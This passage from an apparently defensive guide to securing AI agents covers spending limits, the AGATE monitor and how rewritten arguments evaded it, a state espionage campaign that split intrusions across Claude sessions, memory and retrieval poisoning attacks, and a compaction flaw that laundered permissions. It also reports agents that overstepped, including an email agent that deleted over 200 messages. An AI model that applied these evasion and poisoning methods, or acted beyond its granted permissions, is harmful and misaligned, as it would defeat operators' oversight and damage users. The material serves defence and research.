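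Rules about effects also help when an attacker changes route. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the tool that runs commands in OpenClaw, another agent harness, the number of attack chains that reached their goal by reading files rose from 3 to 8. They did not compare the same attacks before and after, so the increase only hints that blocking one route shifts attacks to another.

### Cumulative limits

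Suppose that a shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to $100 each. A dishonest customer who asks for $90 at a time can go on indefinitely, since every refund passes. To prevent this, the monitor keeps a running total $S$ and allows a refund of $x$ dollars only if

$$x\le 100\quad\text{and}\quad S+x\le 500.$$

Five refunds of $90 total $450. A sixth would bring the total to $540, so the monitor blocks it. The customer could still get another $50, but the shop's loss can't exceed $500.

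The designer has to decide which refunds count toward a limit. An attacker can get around a limit per conversation by starting a new one, and a limit per customer by using several names. A daily limit of $500 still allows $15,000 in a 30-day month. A company might therefore set one limit for each customer and another for all refunds in a month. If the overall limit is low, an attacker can use it up and prevent honest customers from getting refunds. Once a limit is reached, the system should send further refund requests to staff rather than reject them.

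Two sessions can also exceed a limit if they check it at the same moment. With $360 already paid, each check allows another $90, and the two refunds bring the total to $540. The refund software should check the total and add the new amount in one uninterrupted operation before it sends the money. If the payment fails, the software can subtract the amount.

The assistant's £50 refund limit has the same gap as the shop's $100 limit. The table lists some rules the company could add, with made-up figures.

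| What has already happened | What the monitor then does | How long the record lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has read a customer's record | Blocks outside web requests and mail to anyone but that customer | Until a fresh context |
| The assistant has opened one firm's bid | Blocks access to rival bids | Until a fresh context |
| An employee has entered a supplier's account number | Requires a different employee to approve the first payment to it | Until that payment |
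| A customer has received £150 in refunds this month | Sends further requests to staff | The calendar month |
| Refunds to all customers have reached £2,000 this month | Sends further requests to staff | The calendar month |

### How AGATE checks a call

AGATE combines several kinds of history in one monitor. The operator first writes a declaration outside the conversation. It says which tools the agent may use, which files need protection and which destinations are trusted. Ordinary software then makes every decision, without asking a language model. The full design works as follows:

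1. **Record sources.** When the agent reads a file, web page or tool result, AGATE records where the content came from and stores fingerprints of 12-character pieces of it. It also records the paths of files, including files the agent writes, so it can connect a later command to a file that the agent created earlier.
2. **Look for permission.** When the agent proposes a call, AGATE checks whether the operator has permitted the tool in general or whether a grant covers this particular call. An explicit prohibition overrides both. If there is neither permission nor prohibition, a person has to approve the call.
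3. **Compare the data with its sources.** If the call would cross a boundary, such as sending something outside, AGATE compares the fields that carry data with the recorded fingerprints and paths. It blocks the call if the policy forbids moving that source's data to that destination. A grant for the tool does not override this.
4. **Check for known dangerous commands.** Six fixed patterns cover such things as wiping logs.
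5. **Check for repetition.** A ledger of effects lists the targets of earlier calls that crossed a boundary. A second call to the same target needs new approval, even if its grant has not run out.
6. **Use up the grant.** If everything passes, AGATE subtracts one use from the grant and adds any amount to its total. Only then does the call go out.

When nobody is available to approve a call, AGATE blocks it and keeps it for the operator to review.

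An approval by the user creates a grant for one exact request. Let $s$ be the session, $t$ the tool, $a$ the arguments and $u$ the current time. AGATE stores a digest $H(t,a)$, a short code computed from the tool and its arguments, and the grant covers a later call only if

$$s=s_g,\quad H(t,a)=h_g,\quad u\le e_g,\quad n_g<N_g,$$

where $s_g$ and $h_g$ are the session and digest at the time of approval, $e_g$ is the expiry time, $n_g$ counts the uses so far and $N_g$ is the maximum. By default a grant lasts 30 minutes and allows three uses. If the agent changes the recipient or any other argument, the digest no longer matches and the user has to approve the new request. The operator can also issue broader grants in advance, with limits on the amount per call and in total.

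In AGATE, grants come only from the operator's declaration or from an approval event that the harness reports. In one test, a file of stored notes included a claim that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. With no tools permitted in advance, AGATE blocked the refund call because text in a file can't create a grant.

The ledger deliberately ignores most of a request's content and groups file changes by path, web requests by host and path, and most other calls by tool and target. If an attacker has the agent send a secret to one address in ten parts, the parts have different content but the same target, so AGATE requests approval for every part after the first. An attacker would avoid this check by sending each part to a different address.

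In the DNS case, the third step is the one that should work. AGATE would have recorded the contents of `checksum.txt`, found the same characters in the DNS request, and blocked it because the domain was not on the trusted list. None of the six fixed patterns would apply. Zhang and colleagues make clear that this explains the design and is not a result.

### What got past AGATE, and what it blocked by mistake

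Zhang and colleagues tested AGATE on twelve business tasks, including refunds, messages and mailbox maintenance. In one task, stored notes falsely claimed that the user had approved permanently deleting mail. AGATE blocked a call because it contained data from a source the policy restricted. The agent then rewrote the arguments, and its next call reached the deletion tool, which was a harmless imitation.

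The comparison in the third step failed because it looks for copied text, and the rewritten arguments no longer matched. An attacker could get the same result by having the agent translate or paraphrase a secret. The full design decodes a few common encodings before comparing, but the tested version didn't, and no list of encodings would cover a paraphrase. A grant tied to exact arguments would not cover a rewritten call, but a tool that the operator has permitted in general doesn't need a grant. Permanent deletion should therefore always require one, since that rule depends on the call's effect rather than the wording of its arguments.

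AGATE also blocked eight calls across six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios. In five of those calls, the agent was reusing text from a file as the task required. Two were blocked because of mistaken matches between file names, and one was blocked correctly under the policy the researchers had set. The researchers did not measure how many tasks failed as a result. An agent that summarises one document and puts a passage from it in another performs much the same operations as one that leaks a secret, so the policy has to define which destinations are acceptable for which sources.

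Some false alarms are easier to prevent. AGATE had been searching both the agent's commands and its explanations of them, and the explanations often repeated something the agent had just read. Four false alarms disappeared when Zhang and colleagues limited the search to fields that carry data to the tool.

On DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could block calls, the agent made the expected business call in 2 of the 12 tasks. One was the mailbox deletion and the other was a legitimate message. On OpenCode, where AGATE only recorded calls, the agent made the expected call in all 12. The two setups differed in both harness and blocking, so the difference in results can't be attributed to AGATE alone. Zhang and colleagues have not yet compared the same harness with and without each check, or shown that AGATE reaches the same decision however an attacker splits a task.

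### Harmful tasks split across requests and sessions

A malicious user can divide a harmful task so that no single session contains enough of it to look suspicious. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a large case. In September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' systems. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state, targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

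The attackers built software that divided each intrusion into tasks such as scanning a network, testing a password or extracting data. Each task looked legitimate by itself. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software kept track of the attack across sessions, collected the results and decided which task came next, so each Claude instance could work without the full malicious context. Dividing an attack this way defeats a monitor in the same way as a chain of tool calls, although this wasn't context poisoning, because the attackers were Claude's users.

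Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the group's software made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. This is Anthropic's own report, and the company could see only how the group used Claude. But it suggests that a pattern across many sessions can reveal an attack when the individual tasks don't.

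A company can face a much smaller version of this. Suppose a dishonest employee, or a thief with the employee's password, asks the office assistant for one customer record per session. Every session obeys the limit of one customer, but at 40 sessions a day, that person could copy all 2,000 records on a customer list in 50 days. The monitor could prevent this by counting how many different customers each employee looks up in a week and enforcing a limit. A thief with several employees' passwords could keep each account below that limit, so the customer database should also keep a total for all employees.

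A history that ends with the session can't catch harm that builds up across sessions. AGATE keeps a separate ledger for each session, with room for about 128 recent entries, so it would not detect a request repeated in a new session, though it does carry over some source records. AGATE also separates the roles of user and operator, and the operator can turn off user approvals so that an employee can't create a grant for a forbidden action. On a personal computer, the user is also the operator, so nobody else can set that limit.

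### Monitors that read the whole sequence

Counters and state machines catch only the combinations that somebody has thought of. A language model that reads the whole history might also notice unexpected ones. Li and colleagues came close to testing this by adding two instructions to the agent's system prompt. The first told GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of each tool call in light of the full conversation. It reduced the attack success rate from 87.4 to 58.6 percent on the first attempt at the final step, but the attacker adapted, and by the third attempt the rate was back to 86.7 percent. The second told the model to summarise the user's overall goal, and the final rate was 87.0 percent. Guidelines drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments remained more effective, with a final rate of 78.1 percent, but that is still far too high to rely on them.

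One reason may be that models are worse at refusing a harmful goal they have to work out for themselves. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split 100 harmful requests into two to four fragments, placed the fragments in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, and ended with a neutral request to put the information together. The 15 models they tested responded safely 95 percent of the time on average when the harmful request appeared whole in a long context, but between 40 and 45 percent of the time when they had to assemble it from fragments. The models were good at assembling similar harmless requests, so failure to understand doesn't explain much of the gap. More reasoning before the answer helped but didn't close the gap.

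Neither experiment tested a separate monitor. Li and colleagues asked the agent to monitor itself while helping the user, and Fu and colleagues tested models while they were answering a question. A model whose only task is to look for harm may do better, especially if it sees a list of tool calls and their effects instead of the attacker's explanations. Li and colleagues knew of no study of multi-turn attacks that had used monitors based on logs or changes in the system's state.

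Ordinary software could catch some attacks by comparing the system's state before and after an action. In the ZIP example, the reason for each deletion sounds sensible, but a list of files would show that the last copy of the document was about to be deleted. The harness could first run the deletion on a trial copy of the folder, then name the document that would be lost and ask the user to confirm.

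## Protect memory, stored documents and installed tools

Poisoned text can remain after a session ends. The harness also fills the context from stores that last for months, such as document collections, the assistant's notes, and the descriptions and instructions that come with its tools. An attacker who gets text into one of these stores can affect many later tasks without doing anything more. If an email caused the assistant to write a poisoned note, the email may be gone by the time the note causes harm, and a log of the harmful session would show only that the assistant read its own notes.

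The model may also trust stored text more than it would have trusted the email. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) write in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents treat retrieved entries as trusted knowledge and that current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from. According to *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, researchers first studied such attacks on fixed document collections. In newer attacks, the agent reads the planted text during an ordinary task and stores it itself.

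### Document collections

A company with thousands of contracts and price lists can't put them all in the context, so it uses retrieval. Software cuts the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Passages about similar things get similar vectors. When an employee asks a question, the software computes the question's vector, finds the $k$ passages whose vectors are closest to it, and adds those passages to the context.

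For a question $q$, a planted passage $p$ has to meet two conditions:

$$p\in \mathrm{top}_k(q)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{LLM}\big(q,\mathrm{top}_k(q)\big)=\text{the attacker's answer}.$$

To succeed, a planted passage must rank among the $k$ passages closest to the question, and it must change the answer once it is in the context. PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou, Geng and colleagues published in 2024, used one part of the passage for each condition. In the simplest version, the passage began with the question itself, which made the vectors similar, and continued with text supporting the false answer. Five such passages per question produced the attacker's answer about 90 percent of the time, in collections of millions of texts. Those tests used old models, but a large collection would not protect a newer model either, because a planted passage competes only with the few passages that address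 the same question. As Bhowmik points out in *The Price of Safety* (2026), retrieval ranks passages by similarity and never checks whether they can be trusted.

One defence has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so that genuine passages can outvote a planted one. This works for facts that appear in many documents. But a supplier's account number may appear in only one, in which case a single forged contract is enough to create a tie.

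Another option is to have a model look for forgeries, but a newer result limits what that can achieve. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, consider any system that has nothing but the text to tell it who wrote what. Suppose one record in the text contains an account number. Let $p_L$ be the probability that the system accepts the number when a legitimate source wrote the record, and $p_A$ the probability when an attacker did. Then

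$$p_L-p_A\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P_L,P_A),$$

where $P_L$ and $P_A$ are the distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the attacker imitates genuine records perfectly, the distance is 0 and the system accepts forged numbers exactly as often as genuine ones. A better model or prompt cannot change this. An injected instruction is easier to catch because ordinary documents rarely contain anything like it.

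The company therefore has to control who can add documents. It could keep signed contracts in a collection that only staff can write to, separate from the folder that receives incoming attachments. The harness could then label each retrieved passage with the collection it came from. With this setup, the assistant would miss a genuine new price list until someone on staff files it.

### How a stranger's text becomes a memory

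Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, attacked ElizaOS, a framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built with it managed more than $25 million. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker writes to the agent on Discord, a chat service. The message contains instructions that redirect transfers to the attacker and ends with an ordinary question.
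2. The agent answers only the question but stores the whole message.
3. Later, another user asks the agent on the social network X to send some cryptocurrency.
4. The agent uses one memory for all platforms, so the harness retrieves the attacker's message as part of the history, and the agent sends the money to the attacker.

Patlan and colleagues had already made the agent send real money with a simpler attack, by putting the request in a reply on X. Spotlighting stopped the simpler attack but not the memory attack, probably because the planted text came back as conversation history. They then built a benchmark with more than 150 blockchain tasks and 500 attack cases. Prompt-based defences were again insufficient against corrupted memory, but fine-tuning the model substantially lowered attack success and kept the agent useful on single-step tasks.

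ElizaOS stored whatever people sent it. Many newer agents select what to remember and reword it, and *MemPoison* (2026) notes that this can break attacks that depend on exact wording. Rewording doesn't help against a false statement, because a good paraphrase keeps the statement's meaning.

Dash and colleagues describe four ways for outside text to get into such a memory. The text may contain an instruction to remember something, which the agent follows. The system prompt may include an instruction to save anything relevant, and the model may treat the planted text as relevant. The harness may condense a long session into a summary that includes the text. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable skill, which may include a step the attacker added.

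The researchers tested two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 cases. In each case, the agent encountered the planted text during a task, and they checked what it had stored. They then asked a related question in a new session to see whether the stored entry affected the agent's behaviour. The second figure for each agent below is a share of the entries it had stored.

| Planted text | OpenClaw stored it | It then had an effect | Hermes stored it | It then had an effect |
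|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that takes effect when the user says something like "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated until a summary keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Forged record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Extra step in a new skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

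About 5 percent of attempts on OpenClaw and 43 percent on Hermes had an effect in the later session, if we multiply the two rates for each kind of attack and average the results. Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from the harness. Hermes saves more readily and puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model searches it. A company can reduce its exposure a lot by changing the memory settings, though the agent will remember less. The exact rates would differ with other models. For email and web pages, the researchers also put the planted text straight into the prompt instead of having a tool fetch it.

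Detectors did much worse on plausible claims than on commands. One planted document, for example, states that re-entering a password at a certain address is standard procedure for the company's Wi-Fi. It contains no command and looks like a genuine policy. The best of four detectors, PromptArmor, caught 84 percent of the attacks with recognisable commands or patterns but only 43 percent of those without. Adapting it to memory attacks did not help.

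### False permissions in memory

A false memory does the most damage when it seems to give permission, as the forged refund approval in the AGATE tests did. In another of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, based on a published software vulnerability, the agent had to merge events from another system, including a forged user approval, into its own session history. On both harnesses, the agent included the forged approval in its call to write to the history, so a later session could mistake it for a real one.

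Agents also create false permissions without an attacker. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) describe a company that lets an employee buy lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing record lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model that maintains the agent's memory treats this category as part of the permission, so a $6,000 order for refreshments looks authorised.

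The researchers tested this with seven models as memory writers and two as agents that acted on the memory without seeing the original history. Ordinary software kept the true list of permissions. When the writers updated a structured memory bit by bit, the memory wrongly authorised up to 45.4 percent of the unauthorised requests. The agents then carried out the forbidden action in 99.0 percent of trials. When the faulty memories were replaced with correct ones, they did so in 1 trial out of 390. A more careful agent would hardly have helped, since the agents were following the permissions they had.

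Most of the unauthorised actions came from updating the memory in steps. When the memory writer read the whole history at once, its structured memories led to unauthorised actions in 0.8 percent of cases on average, compared with 27.7 percent when it had only the previous memory and the latest messages. With stepwise updates, an early mistake stays in the memory, and the writer no longer has the text that would correct it.

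*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) classifies what a memory writer can do with a source that mentions something but doesn't authorise any action. The writer may omit the information, preserve it with its limits, or upgrade it, which means storing it in a form that implies wider uses than the source permitted. The paper's benchmark scores what the writer retains as well as what it upgrades, because a test that counted only upgrades would give a perfect score to a memory that stored nothing.

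### Summaries of long sessions

The harness condenses long sessions in a step called compaction, and the summary may leave out a restriction. Cerruti and colleagues cite a February 2026 case in which an email agent lost its owner's instruction to ask before acting and deleted more than 200 messages it was only supposed to review.

A summary can also make something the agent read look like a request from the user. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two programming agents, Claude Code and Codex, and each time the harness inserted the summary as a user message. Defences like Progent derive the agent's permissions from the user's request. Software that looks for that request in the latest user message will find the model's summary instead.

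In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. One transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user asked only a question. The harness then compacts the session, and the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent derives new rules from this summary, and the only payment those rules permit is the one to the attacker.

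To check that the summary's position was the cause, the researchers supplied the same kind of summary either as a user message or as a tool result. It led to rules that allowed the attacker's payment in 17 of 30 runs when it was a user message, but changed none of the rules in 28 runs when it was a tool result.

Newer models are good at flagging planted instructions in the summaries they write. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the attacker's account or address in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it, but they rarely flagged planted data. In the most worrying test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice gave a different number, without any instruction. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The rules derived from the summary allowed payment to the account in the notice in 91 percent of cases when GPT-4o wrote them and 59 percent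 when GPT-5.5 did. Rules derived from the user's own messages never allowed it.

Two simple repairs do not solve the problem. If the summary leaves out account numbers, the rules may not restrict the recipient at all. With a prompt that left them out, the attacker's payment was still allowed in 41 percent of banking runs. If the harness moves the summary elsewhere and derives the rules from the latest message alone, the rules for "pay the rent" are derived without the account that the user gave earlier.

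Fei and colleagues instead give the model and the permission software different inputs. The model can still read the summary, but the software gets the user's messages word for word. The harness attaches a tag to each user message as it arrives, computed with a secret key so that nobody without the key can forge one. At compaction, a trusted component copies all the tagged messages and adds another code for verifying their order. Before deriving new rules, the software checks the tags, the order and the number of messages. Without the count, an attacker could drop a later message in which the user cancelled a payment. If any check fails, the agent gets no permissions until the problem is resolved.

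They tested this on 40 attacked sessions:

| Source of the rules | What the agent reads | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest user message | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| All the user's messages | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| All the user's messages | The user's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| Original request, without compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

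The one attack in the fourth row also succeeded without compaction. The checks take less than half a millisecond, so the main work is building them into a harness. The results come from replayed test sessions rather than a product in use. The method can't check values that the user lets a document supply, and it treats text the user pasted as the user's own.

OpenAI changed Codex's built-in reviewer in October 2026 so that it no longer attributes summaries to the user. When the researchers rewrote summaries to include a false request from the user, the old version approved 5 of 33 attacker calls and the new one approved none. A filter like this works as long as the conversation stays inside one program. If the harness reloads the conversation from a file that the agent can edit, an attacker may be able to copy an old user message into a new place. Fei and colleagues use tags to guard against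 this.

### Tools, skills and instruction files

The harness puts the description of every installed tool into the context, even if the task doesn't need that tool. A description can therefore affect how the model uses other tools, even if the model never calls the tool it describes. It can also bypass CaMeL's separation of planning from outside text, because the planning model reads the tool descriptions.

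Fei and colleagues tested a related attack, in which an attacker installs a tool whose description seems to suit the agent's tasks. Progent never permitted this tool when it derived its rules from the user's short follow-up message, but it permitted the tool in 60 of 192 cases when it derived them from a summary of the earlier work.

A skill poses more risk than a description because the agent may run its scripts. Zhou and colleagues note that a downloaded skill may contain unsafe code or ask for excessive access in ways that are hard to recognise from its stated purpose. Skills an agent writes for itself can be just as dangerous. Hermes saves new skills without inspecting them, and when it later revises a skill, it treats every step that ran without an error as correct. A planted step that sends a copy of each report to a stranger would run without errors, so revision would entrench it.

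Instruction files hold a project's standing instructions, and the harness loads them at the start of each session. Claude Code inserts one such file, `CLAUDE.md`, into a user message. If an agent can edit this file, a poisoned web page that it reads in one session can plant instructions that appear to come from the user in later sessions. The agent should be able to read its instruction files but not change them.

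A tool that was safe when the company installed it can become unsafe later. In September 2025, the firm Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, an unofficial package that let agents send mail through the Postmark service. Its first fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. A monitor between the model and the tool would not have detected the copy, because the tool added the extra recipient after the agent had requested an ordinary email to the right person.

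The usual protection is to pin the version. The company reviews one version of the tool and records a digest of its code, instructions and description, and the harness refuses to load anything that doesn't match. Someone then has to review each update, which also delays security fixes. Pinning the description isn't enough for a tool that runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor can change the code without changing the description. The company can only limit the data and credentials that such a tool receives.

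### Keep permissions out of memory

The office assistant can remember that a manager approved a refund, but the memory should not count as the approval. The approval itself should be recorded in a register outside the context, where the refund software can look it up. The assistant's logs shouldn't count as approval either. When Cerruti and colleagues fed an agent's action log back into its memory updates, the memory writers created 171 permission records based on the log alone, compared with 4 when the log lines had no content.

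They also tested four ways to make the memory itself more reliable. Source filtering deletes a permission unless every source it cites is a person who may grant it. With an event log, the model only extracts changes from new messages, and ordinary software works out the current permissions. In the third method, the writer is told to record only permissions from authorised approvers. The fourth rebuilds the memory from the full history after every three blocks of messages.

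| Method | Unauthorised actions, before and after | Legitimate actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Source filtering | 23.5% → 7.3% | 93.1% → 53.2% |
| Event log | 23.4% → 9.3% | 93.0% → 68.6% |
| Instruction to the writer | 27.7% → 13.5% | 94.5% → 92.2% |
| Rebuilding | 27.7% → 4.3% | 94.5% → 96.0% |

The starting figures differ because the researchers averaged the results in two ways. Source filtering blocks so much legitimate work because it also deletes valid permissions that cite a colleague. The instruction helped in procurement and finance, but in cybersecurity it raised the rate of unauthorised actions from 10.5 to 20.4 percent. More of the writer's updates were malformed there, so the harness rejected them and old permissions stayed in force. Rebuilding looks best, but it used up to three times as much input text, and the finance histories ended with a rebuild just before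 the test. In a small procurement test, unauthorised actions rose from 2.5 percent of cases right after a rebuild to 48.1 percent after two more ordinary updates.

None of these methods is reliable enough for refunds, because they all depend on a model to interpret messages about permissions. A grant that a manager enters in the register needs no interpretation. The drawback is that informal permissions, such as a "go ahead" in a message to a colleague, no longer work.

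### Origins, drafts and expiry dates

Other memories, such as a customer's preferred delivery day or the usual way to file an invoice, still need protection. The harness should store each entry's origin with it, using labels like those on other data, and it has to do this when it writes the entry. Fei and colleagues cite a proof by Yedidel Louck that, once an agent's own summaries can hide where something came from, inspecting the content later cannot reliably recover its origin.

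Most of what the office assistant learns comes from email, so most of its notes will be labeled untrusted. It can still use these notes to draft replies or suggest a delivery day, but the monitor won't accept an account number that comes from them.

Some memory entries should be reviewed by a person before the assistant can use them. When an agent tries to write to a protected memory file, AGATE blocks the write and saves the text as a draft, which enters the memory only after the operator approves it. This covers only ordinary write and edit requests, so the harness must also prevent the agent from changing the file in other ways, such as with a shell command.

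A reviewer would probably reject a note saying that a user prefers to skip two-factor login. The false Wi-Fi policy is harder to catch because it looks like something the company might have written. The review screen should show the source of each draft, and the reviewer should check the claim with whoever is responsible for it. Reviewers won't do that for hundreds of notes a day, so the company could let harmless preferences through automatically and hold for review anything that contains a web address, an account number, a procedure or a claim about permission.

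An expiry date limits how long an undetected poisoned entry can do harm. It should run from the last review, not the last use, or a poisoned note that the assistant uses every day would never expire. But someone then has to confirm useful entries again, or they will expire too.

Automatic filters have drawbacks even when nobody attacks. Bhowmik ran four of them on conversations with no planted text. A filter that judged each memory as the agent retrieved it rejected only 2.2 percent of retrieved memories, but 14.9 percent of questions lost at least one. In a sample of 50 rejected memories, 48 gave no good reason to reject them. None of the filters measurably reduced the accuracy of the answers, and all four together used 4.5 percent more tokens. These effects are small for a chatbot, but one missing memory, such as a note that a customer has moved, could do more harm when an assistant takes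 actions.

The filter that checked origins raised no false alarms in this test, but only because it never rejected anything. The conversations did not record where each message came from, so the software treated everything as coming from the user. A company that sees no false alarms from such a filter should check whether its messages have origin labels.

### Removing a poisoned entry

By the time an employee finds a false note in the assistant's memory, the assistant may have copied the claim into a weekly summary, a customer's record and a new skill. Deleting the note doesn't remove the copies, and the assistant may use one of them to recreate the note.

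The harness can find the copies only if it has recorded which entries were in the context when the assistant wrote each new entry. It can then follow these links from the poisoned source and quarantine every entry they lead to. This will catch many sound entries, since a note can be in the context without affecting what the assistant writes. Quarantine is better than immediate deletion because staff can restore the entries that prove sound.

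The company should not expect the model to correct its memory over time. In Cerruti and colleagues' tests with step-by-step updates, errors persisted in 98 percent of cases, even when the writer could choose from up to eight versions of each memory. It is cleaner to rebuild the affected memory from the original messages, leaving out the poisoned one. For as long as the company wants that option, it has to keep those messages, including the customer data in them, where the agent can't alter them.

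Restoring the memory doesn't undo the assistant's actions, so staff need to search for those separately. They can use the same links to find the emails and refunds the assistant produced while the note was in its context.

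## Decide which checks need a rule, a model or a person

The limits so far leave a lot of work to staff, who have to deal with changed bank accounts, larger refunds, blocked payments and draft memories. Each of these requests is reasonable, but together they may be so numerous that staff stop reading them. The company therefore has to decide whether ordinary software, a language model or a person should make each check. A designer can work through these steps:

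1. Write down which facts would settle the question. For a payment, they include who owns the account and what the company ordered.
2. If software can look up those facts and somebody can state the right answer in advance, write a rule. This covers permitted destinations, amounts, running totals and the origins of values.
3. If the answer depends on what words mean, consider a model. Ask it a question with only a few possible answers, keep outside text away from it if possible, and work out what a wrong answer would cost.
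4. If the answer depends on what somebody wants, or on a fact missing from every trusted record, ask the person who knows.
5. Run the rules first. Approval by a model or an employee should not override a prohibition, and if a check gives no answer, the action should wait.

For the office assistant, the result might look like this:

| Question | Who or what decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is this account on file for the supplier? | Rule | The supplier file has the answer |
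| Would this refund exceed the monthly limit? | Rule | The refund software keeps the total |
| May the customer list leave the company? | Rule (never) | No task of the assistant's needs it |
| Is this email a complaint, an invoice or an order? | Model | Wording varies, and a mistake only puts the email in the wrong queue |
| Does a changed plan still serve the request? | Model, after rules on permitted addresses | The answer depends on meaning |
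| Which emails are urgent? | The employee, once | Only the employee knows what they mean by it |
| Has the printing firm changed banks? | A person, by phone | The only evidence is the email itself |
| Does this customer deserve a £200 refund? | A person | The customer supplied most of the evidence |

Rules can stop some attacks that use only permitted tools and recipients. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Planted text in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, but the researchers' monitor has recorded what went into the file and checks this against the user's restriction. In tests with two small open models,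 the monitor reduced the malicious runs that caused a forbidden effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. It did this without asking a person or another model, though each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

When its records about an action are incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown". The researchers blocked these actions in their tests, but they suggest sending them to a person with a statement of what is missing.

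### The dispute over model judges

The main objection to using a model as a judge is that text which fools the agent may fool the judge too. Xiang and colleagues agree that this is a danger when the judge reads raw outside text, and they criticise several published defences for it, including AgentArmor, in which a model reads the text to work out how data flowed through the agent. But they argue that some decisions depend on context in ways nobody can write down as rules. They propose letting a model make these decisions, but showing it only structured proposals and asking it narrow questions.

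In their example of the retired web address, the billing service returns error 410, which means that the address is gone for good, and the agent finds a replacement in the documentation. The harness could then give the judge a record like this:

```
request:   fetch last week's sales and plot the trend
old step:  GET billing.example.com/v1/invoices
result:    410
new step:  GET billing.example.com/v2/invoices/search
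question:  would the new step fetch the data this request needs?
answer:    yes / no
```

Before the judge sees the record, software can check that the new address is on the same host and that the step only reads data and uses the same credential. The judge then has to decide whether an invoice search is a sensible source for last week's sales, which a rule that compares characters can't do. If the new address were on an unfamiliar host, the harness should ask a person, because nothing in the record shows who runs that host.

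The judge never sees the documentation, so instructions planted there can't reach it directly. But an attacker may have chosen the new address, and a path like `/v2/approved-by-finance` would expose the judge to a false claim. The harness can reduce this risk by accepting only addresses from a list that the billing service publishes. Because the documentation is hidden, the judge also can't check whether it recommends the new address. Xiang and colleagues report no tests of their proposed design.

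Xiang and colleagues also suggest having the agent's model repeat each instruction it intends to follow, so that software can search the context for where the instruction came from. The harness could then block instructions from outside, ask the user about them, or accept them only from sources where the agent expected instructions before opening them, such as an installation guide. An attacker could tell the model not to repeat the planted instruction. The researchers reply that the model should repeat this request too, because it is also an instruction, but that helps only if the model does so.

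Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge already in use that follows a similar principle. Rules are applied first, and they allow read-only tools and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo, without further checks. For most other actions, the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the judge's decision, and it removes tool results because they may contain planted text. If a file contains an instruction to upload passwords to a stranger's server and the agent tries to follow it, the judge receives the upload call without the instruction, and nothing in the user's messages requests the upload.

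Anthropic found that the judge did worse on actions beyond the user's wishes when it could also read the explanations and tool results. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. The version Anthropic chose wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

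Like other checks against the user's request, this kind of judge would probably approve a payment to the thief's account, so it can't replace a check on origins. It also relies on the harness to identify the user's messages correctly. Codex's reviewer approved some of the attacker's calls when the harness attributed altered summaries to the user.

### Questions no model can settle

Suppose a user asks for a summary of all urgent emails. Xiang and colleagues point out that "urgent" could mean having a deadline within 24 hours or having a particular label, and that even a perfect model couldn't know which the user meant. The assistant can ask once, and the harness can save the answer as a setting. If the user chooses the deadline definition, any sender can make an email urgent by mentioning a deadline. That does little harm in a summary, but it would be a problem if urgent invoices skipped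 a check.

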